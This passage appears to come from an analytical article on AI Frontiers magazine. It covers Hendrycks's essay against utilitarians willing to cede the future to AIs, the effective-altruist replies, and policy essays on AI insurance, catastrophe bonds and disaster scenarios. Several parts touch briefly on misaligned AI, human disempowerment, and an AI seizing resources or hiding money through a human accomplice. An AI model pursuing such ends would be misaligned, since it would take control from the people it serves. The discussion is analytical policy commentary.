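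Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, found the weakness in this soon after the paper came out, in *Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*. Suppose the original billion are in misery, at −100, and the 99 billion newcomers are slightly less miserable, at −90. The same calculation now raises the score from −100 to about −99.9, so creating 99 billion wretched lives counts as an improvement. Hendrycks describes the credit-sharing rule as optional, so he could drop it, but then he would lose this defence against replacement.

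Adelstein also objects that, under Eigenism, a parent should save a stranger's child over their own if the stranger's child were more similar to the parent. This is less convincing, because Hendrycks's estimates draw heavily on shared time and conversation, and few strangers' children could match a parent's own on those. A deeper objection is that Eigenism gives the wrong reason for love. Adelstein argues that people should help their spouses for the spouses' sake, not because a spouse is partly oneself.

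*Suicidal Compassion* later quoted Adelstein as a utilitarian willing to hand power to AIs, but didn't mention that he had written a detailed critique of the theory it recommended.

### The replies from effective altruists

A member of the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, shared the essay in a post titled *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*. The member disagreed with its conclusions but thought it better informed than most attacks on the movement, and wanted effective altruists to have an answer ready. Commenters on the post offered several answers.

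One commenter pointed out that effective altruists are "almost obsessively" concerned with preventing human extinction. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation at the core of the movement, lists extinction and the permanent disempowerment of humanity among the dangers to prevent in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*. On the day Hendrycks's essay appeared, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, had put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. Hendrycks believes Anthropic has the strongest concentration of utilitarians, yet Hubinger was publicly warning of the outcome that utilitarians supposedly accept.

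Hendrycks partly answers this objection. He writes that Bostrom's former institute sometimes distinguished "x-risk", a threat to all intelligent life from Earth including AIs, from "hx-risk", a threat to humans. A future of blissful AIs and no people would be a disaster only in the second sense, so someone could campaign against x-risk and still accept human extinction. But 80,000 Hours writes about humanity losing control, which is also what Hendrycks fears. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, asks it to work on AI welfare, but also on the concentration of power among humans. The movement's leaders take AI wellbeing seriously, as Hendrycks claims, but he hasn't shown that they would put it before human survival.

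Another commenter argued that successionism is a bad reason to build superhuman AI soon. A misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, would pursue arbitrary ends and have no particular interest in anyone's wellbeing, including its own. Someone replied that a misaligned AI could still make itself very happy. That is possible, but a utilitarian could hardly count on it, so until alignment is solved, a careful utilitarian has much the same reason for caution as everyone else. The objection doesn't apply to Hendrycks's vote scenario, though, because the utilitarians in it believe that the AIs already share their values.

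The most philosophical complaint came from a commenter who said Hendrycks rejects impartiality because he dislikes its implications. The commenter noted that slave owners would also have disliked being told to count everyone equally, and they were wrong. Philosophers do often test theories against strong intuitions, and the intuition that humanity should survive is a better test than a slave owner's desire for profit. But the essay offers little argument against impartiality beyond the discomfort it causes.

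The same method can be used against Eigenism. One commenter calculated that the family dog has about 75% of the weight of all foreign strangers combined; the table's figures give roughly 78%. The commenter also asked whether caring more about people closer to oneself would justify racism or nationalism. Hendrycks had already written in the paper that shared race gives only "negligible" reasons for concern. Adelstein replied that it should give none. The table is less reassuring about nationalism, since a stranger from one's own culture counts about 12 times as much as a foreign one.

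Hendrycks doesn't seem to have replied in the thread.

#### The proposal for government

The forum's commenters did not address Hendrycks's political conclusion, although it has the most direct consequences. He wants Americans to see utilitarian influence as a "severe insider threat", a term that security officials use for employees who might betray their organisation. He doesn't explain how the government would recognise a utilitarian or what it would do next. It could set rules for the values that companies train into their models and enforce them by testing the models. Or it could vet employees for their moral beliefs, which would be much harder to reconcile with freedom of thought.

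He argues on democratic grounds that because most of the public rejects utilitarianism, it shouldn't guide a technology that affects everyone. He cites no poll, though he is probably right that few people would accept extinction for the sake of happy AIs. But the same argument applies to Eigenism, which is only a few months old and has far fewer adherents than utilitarianism.

Later in September, *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) described the Trump administration's attacks on the movement. The administration complained that effective altruists promote AI "doom", which is almost the reverse of Hendrycks's complaint. An official looking for reasons to exclude them from AI companies could use either complaint, which made the proposal less abstract.

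### The Williams essay and the missing defence

The magazine published the second essay, *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, on 19 November, ten weeks after the first. Williams (2026) argues in the summary that the movement has grown too close to AI companies and is too open to handing the future to AI, and calls for "humanists" to take the lead instead. The magazine's keywords for the essay include Anthropic's share sale, conflicts of interest and a ban on superintelligence.

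Others had already connected the share sale with the movement. In September, Torres (2026) predicted in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough* that the sale would bring effective altruism billions of dollars. Shareholdings and donations leave records, so a financial tie of that size would be easier to check than Hendrycks's claims about what people privately believe.

The magazine had not published a rebuttal to either essay by 19 November. Judging by titles and summaries, none of the articles AI Frontiers listed between the two essays defends utilitarianism or effective altruism. The editors can publish replies quickly, as they did in 2025, when Weil's answer to Frazier on liability appeared after eight days. They had also printed Arnold's criticism of Hendrycks's deterrence plan, so they were willing to publish criticism of the editor-in-chief. Perhaps nobody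 submitted a defence. But Adelstein was an obvious person to ask, since one of the essays quoted him and he had already written thousands of words on the subject.

Defences of effective altruism appeared elsewhere. Olvera (2026), in *Effective Altruism is about asking questions*, published in her own newsletter on 8 October, credits the movement with saving about 340,000 lives through charities that provide aid such as bed nets and malaria medicine. She was mainly answering the administration and the press, and she argued that many members, even in AI safety, don't believe AI will kill everyone. Hendrycks and Williams wrote little about that side of the movement in AI Frontiers.

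The magazine also published people who take the interests of AIs seriously. In the weeks before *Suicidal Compassion*, Heather Alexander argued that American states were banning legal personhood for AI too early and should keep their options open. On 17 September, eight days after Hendrycks's essay, the philosopher Jeff Sebo explained that consciousness, sentience and agency could each be a reason that something matters morally, and that an AI might have one without the others.

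Sebo's inclusion is better evidence of the magazine's openness. In *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (2025), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argue that Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* endorses principles that invite people to rank human interests far below those of animals or AIs, although Sebo himself draws milder conclusions. An editor who wanted to exclude such ideas probably wouldn't have invited him to write a guide. But Sebo's article is about which AIs might matter morally and Alexander's is about the law, and neither addresses Hendrycks's question of whether humans may put themselves first.

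Jim Shinn's essay of 24 September is closer to the editor's views. It treats deterrence as a starting point for cooperation between the US and China, and builds on "mutual assured AI malfunction", the plan for deterrence by sabotage that Hendrycks co-authored.

*Suicidal Compassion* is labeled "Guest Commentary", but so is the magazine's own welcome post, so the label means little. The lack of disclosure about Eigenism is more serious. Hendrycks had been similarly vague about his own role in the 2025 essay on interpretability. An outside editor might have insisted on a sentence of disclosure. Oliver Zhang, the executive editor and Hendrycks's co-founder at CAIS, was not well placed to do so, since Hendrycks thanks him in the acknowledgements of the Eigenism paper. The two senior editors, Goldstein and Holliday, are philosophers and could have judged the argument, but the magazine hasn't said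 whether either of them handled the essay.

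## Who reads it and whether it has affected policy, up to December 2026

AI Frontiers promised its writers an audience of technical experts, academics and policymakers, but the size of that audience isn't public. The Center for AI Safety gives no subscriber figure on its newsletters page, and Apple shows no listener figures for the center's audio versions of the essays. Reletter, a newsletter directory, shows subscriber numbers only to paying customers.

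Reletter's public count of reader reactions showed 7, 16, 29, 22 and 8 for the magazine's five latest issues in mid-June 2026. These numbers are low for a magazine that had been running for 14 months, but they only set a minimum for its readership. Most people read newsletters without reacting to them, and a civil servant has good reason not to publicly endorse an essay on export controls. The count also leaves out people who read on the website or listen to the audio.

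Comments show that some readers know the subject, but they rarely show what those readers do for a living. Citations are better evidence of expert readers. In July 2026, *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a long report on insuring AI agents, cited one of the magazine's essays. The report's 37 authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, the broker Aon and the insurers QBE and Generali. Another author, Gabriel Weil, co-wrote the cited essay, so this is partly a self-citation.

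Citations in testimony, government documents and the press would be better evidence of influence on policy, but nobody seems to have collected them. Even a full count would miss uncited uses, such as a legislator's aide using an essay's idea in a memo without naming the source.

### Writing for governments

The magazine's intended readers are easier to identify than its actual ones. AI Frontiers listed 25 articles between 19 June and 19 November 2026, a little over one a week and roughly twice the pace of the previous winter. It filed 14 under Policy and Regulation, five under Technology and Research, four under Peace and Security and two under Jobs and Economy. The categories are loose, and Hendrycks's essay on utilitarians is under Technology and Research although he ends it by asking the government to act.

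In several of the 14 articles, the author asks for something that a particular official could grant. One wants America's Seed Fund, a federal programme for startups, to back companies that protect society against AI's dangers. Another would give the government a right to pause AI development rather than nationalise it. These articles show whom the editors want to reach, but not whether those people read them.

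The magazine can also respond quickly to events. On 12 June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, days after their release. A week later the magazine published advice for European policymakers by Afek Shamir, an analyst at RAND Europe.

*What Export Controls on Anthropic's Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) predicted that the US would probably restore access to the models. The order also covered foreigners working inside American AI companies, so keeping it would have been close to telling Anthropic to stop developing models. Shamir thought Europe would lose little in the meantime, because other models were good enough for most work. He wanted Europe to build data centres in the longer term that American companies would need. Computing power was so scarce that Anthropic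 had agreed to pay its competitor xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent it.

A reader found a weakness in this plan. The order had reached people in American offices, so Washington's power came from its legal authority over the company rather than from the location of the servers. Europe could host all of Anthropic's computers and still lose access. Shamir would presumably answer that hosting them makes a ban more expensive for the US, which is true, but a government that thinks its security is at stake may impose one anyway.

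The US lifted the ban after several weeks, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank, so Shamir's prediction was right. But he was advising Europe, and there is no reason to think he changed anyone's mind in Washington. He also didn't start the European debate, since his essay began with politicians who were already demanding that Europe build its own AI. In its summary, the magazine called the controls a possible "wake-up call" for Europe. European experts quoted by The Decoder used the same phrase, as did members of the European Parliament in a debate that CEPA described.

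### Insuring against AI disasters

In 2026 AI Frontiers published three essays on using insurance to make AI safer. Any influence the magazine had is easier to look for in a repeated proposal like this one.

Insurance can work as a form of regulation. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, explains that nearly all major oil ports refuse tankers without liability cover. When tankers carrying Iranian oil couldn't get insurance, they couldn't unload, and Iran's exports fell. An insurer that refused to cover a reckless AI company might restrain it in the same way. But insurers normally set prices from records of past losses, and AI catastrophes have no such record. One disaster could also cost more than an insurer has.

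#### Catastrophe bonds

*Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, which Daniel Reti and Gabriel Weil published in AI Frontiers on 28 January 2026, proposes getting the money from investors instead, through catastrophe bonds. Investors in these bonds lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster occurs. Insurers already use them for hurricanes and earthquakes.

Under the proposal, an AI developer would set up a separate legal entity to sell the bond. The entity would hold investors' money, the principal, in safe assets, and the developer would pay investors a yearly coupon. If the disaster happened, the entity would use the principal to pay for the damage. Otherwise, investors would get it back when the bond ended.

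Suppose investors put up $100 million, and each year there is a 2% chance of a disaster that takes all of it. The expected loss is 2% of $100 million, or $2 million a year. Investors want much more than that, because they could lose everything and nobody knows whether 2% is right. Reti and Weil therefore add the expected loss multiplied by four to six. With a multiple of five, the coupon is:

2% + (5 × 2%) = 12%, or $12 million a year

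Investors would make an average of $10 million a year after expected losses, plus any interest on the safe assets. Ignoring that interest, they would break even if the true chance of disaster were 12%, six times the estimate. This margin is expensive for the developer, whose coupon payments would add up to the full $100 million of cover in a little over eight years without a disaster.

A real bond gives some idea of how expensive this is. Investors in Galileo Re, a $67.5 million bond, accepted a 6% return above the yield on the collateral for an expected loss of 2.16%, according to the trade publication Artemis. That return is less than three times the expected loss, even though the bond covers US terrorism as well as hurricanes. Its sponsor could use established risk models for both. Reti and Weil give no calculation for their 2%.

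They also want the bonds to reward safety. An independent body would score each developer's precautions in a "Catastrophic Risk Index", and developers with worse scores would pay a higher coupon. The incentive would be small at first. If a bad score raised the coupon on $100 million of bonds from 10% to 14%, the developer would pay an extra $4 million a year, which a company spending billions on computing could easily ignore.

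The coverage would also be small. Reti and Weil suppose that five developers might each pay about $10 million a year, enough to support $350 million to $500 million of principal. Weil later cited an estimate that COVID-19 cost the US $16 trillion, which is 32,000 times the higher figure. They hope the market will reach $3 billion to $5 billion within years, but even that would cover almost none of such a loss.

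The hardest part is defining the disaster. Reti and Weil discuss three kinds of trigger:

- Court-awarded damages would be accurate, but victims might wait years for the money.
- A measurable event, such as an AI gaining control of resources above some limit, would allow faster payment, but someone has to choose events that reliably indicate a catastrophe.
- Total AI losses across the industry would avoid disputes about which company was responsible, but careful companies would share the cost of careless ones.

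They suggest combining triggers, for example by setting money aside after a technical failure and releasing it once a court confirms who was liable. One reader commenting on the newsletter edition of AI Frontiers called the section on triggers "a little hand wavy" and asked what would happen if an AI held its money through a human accomplice. Another pointed out that the worst catastrophes would leave no courts to award damages.

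Reti and Weil argue that if nobody bought the bonds, this would suggest that AI was more dangerous than developers assumed. It might, but investors could also stay away because they didn't understand the triggers, or because an AI disaster would probably bring down their technology shares too. Reti and Weil acknowledge the problem with shares and suggest that investors hedge by betting against technology companies.

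The idea of using these bonds for AI was at least a year old. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) had already discussed them as a way for insurers to pass AI risks to global capital markets. For general readers, the essay added a rough price and an explanation of how the money would move. Reti has a commercial interest in the subject. According to his AI Frontiers profile, *Daniel Reti*, he runs Exona Lab, a startup that measures AI risk. Investors would need such measurements to price the bonds.

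Trout and colleagues cited this essay in their July insurance report for the claim that bond prices could reveal what investors know about extreme risks, but argued that AI companies know too much that investors don't. Someone would still have to assess the risk before selling a bond, so bonds can't replace standards, underwriting and audits. They also noted that catastrophe bonds provide only about 0.5% of cyber insurance cover. They still thought the bonds could be one part of a larger system, alongside a mutual insurer owned by the AI companies and a government backstop. No developer appears to have issued an AI catastrophe bond by early December 2026.

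#### Insurers instead of auditors

*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026), published on 29 July, discusses the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties had introduced in the House that month. The bill would require the largest AI developers to hire government-licensed organisations to audit how they manage risk. Connecticut had already created a pilot programme that could approve up to five such organisations.

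Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own auditors. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks could shop around for the credit-rating agency that would give their securities the best grade, and he expects AI companies to look for lenient auditors in the same way. The government could revoke lenient auditors' licences, but to identify them it would need the expertise it was relying on auditors to provide.

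He would require developers to buy liability insurance instead. The government would set the minimum cover. An insurer would examine the developer's models, safety tests and release plans, and set a premium. It would keep monitoring the company and reassess it after a major change, such as a new training run on the largest scale. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose its own money when claims came in, whereas a lenient auditor might lose only its reputation.

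The argument works for harms that an insurer can afford to cover. Weil concedes that it fails for the largest harms, because an insurer they bankrupted couldn't pay the claims, so it has little reason to include them in its prices. For those harms he proposes other measures, including making all frontier developers share the cost of a catastrophe caused by one of them. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment and protection against theft, would make extreme disasters less likely.

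Insurers may also not want the business. Trout and colleagues report that some are already excluding AI from existing policies. If none would cover a developer at any price, compulsory insurance would amount to a ban. Weil welcomes that result when a company can't afford the premium because its practices are dangerous, but insurers might also refuse because they don't understand the technology. Weil answers that they have priced new risks before, such as satellites and nuclear reactors, by charging more where evidence was limited.

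Little of this began with the magazine. Weil had discussed harms too large for any insurer in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024). On 8 April 2025, the day after AI Frontiers published its first post, Weil and Arnold (2025) sent comments on insurance to a California working group on AI policy. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), by Cristian Trout, who works for a company that insures AI, proposed compulsory government cover for developers. His *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which thanks Weil in its acknowledgements, examined when insurers make good regulators. The magazine essay applied this work to a pending bill and explained it to readers who had not seen the papers.

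Ten days later, Gillian Hadfield and a co-author defended the FRONTIER Act's approach in Fortune (2026). Weil had criticised Hadfield's proposal for licensed private regulators. Hadfield and her co-author expect independent verification to come first and make an insurance market possible, while Weil wants the insurers to be the verifiers. CSIS also recommends licensing independent verifiers, along with preparing a federal backstop for insurers.

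Weil wrote that Congress could adopt his plan by amending the bill. It is not known whether any member has proposed this. Even if one has, it would be hard to tell whether the essay was the reason, because Weil regularly advises legislators and could have persuaded the member in a meeting.

#### Asking insurers to price imagined disasters

Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) approached the lack of data differently in an essay of 24 August. Daniel Carpenter, a professor of government at Harvard, and his co-authors want the US government to copy a yearly exercise it already runs for terrorism under an insurance programme created after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

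1. The Treasury's Federal Insurance Office writes a detailed scenario. In 2026 terrorists crash a hijacked cargo plane into data centres in Virginia while others attack a large cloud-computing provider.
2. Insurers estimate what they would have to pay for damaged property, lost business and injuries.
3. They work out how much of the loss would fall on them and how much on the government, which pays most of the cost above a threshold.
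4. An outside company combines the answers and gives the Treasury anonymous totals.

All but the smallest insurers in the programme have had to take part since 2017, and at least 90% of relevant insurers respond. In one scenario, an attack on nuclear power plants caused total losses of more than $240 billion. The whole terrorism programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run.

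For AI, the government would write scenarios such as a financial collapse or a massive cyberattack. Carpenter and his co-authors expect officials to learn from writing them even if the loss estimates are poor, because a detailed scenario can reveal precautions worth taking now. They concede that an AI disaster might set off others around the world and be much harder to estimate than a single attack.

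In the exercise, insurers would estimate what a disaster would cost if it happened, but a catastrophe bond requires an estimate of expected loss, which also depends on how likely the disaster is. Even if every insurer agreed that an AI cyberattack would cost $50 billion, investors would still not know whether to expect one every 20 years or every 2,000.

This proposal also came from earlier research. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, December 2025) had proposed combining invented catastrophes with insurers' methods of estimating losses. A month before the essay, the July insurance report had named the same Treasury office and terrorism programme as a possible source of AI scenarios. The essay made the idea easier to picture by explaining a government exercise that few people outside insurance know about. It also referred to the magazine's earlier argument for catastrophe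 bonds, so the magazine's contributors were among its readers.

It is not known whether the Treasury has considered the plan. Its 2026 scenario involved data centres and a cloud provider, but was about terrorism and was written before the essay appeared, so it was not a response to the plan.
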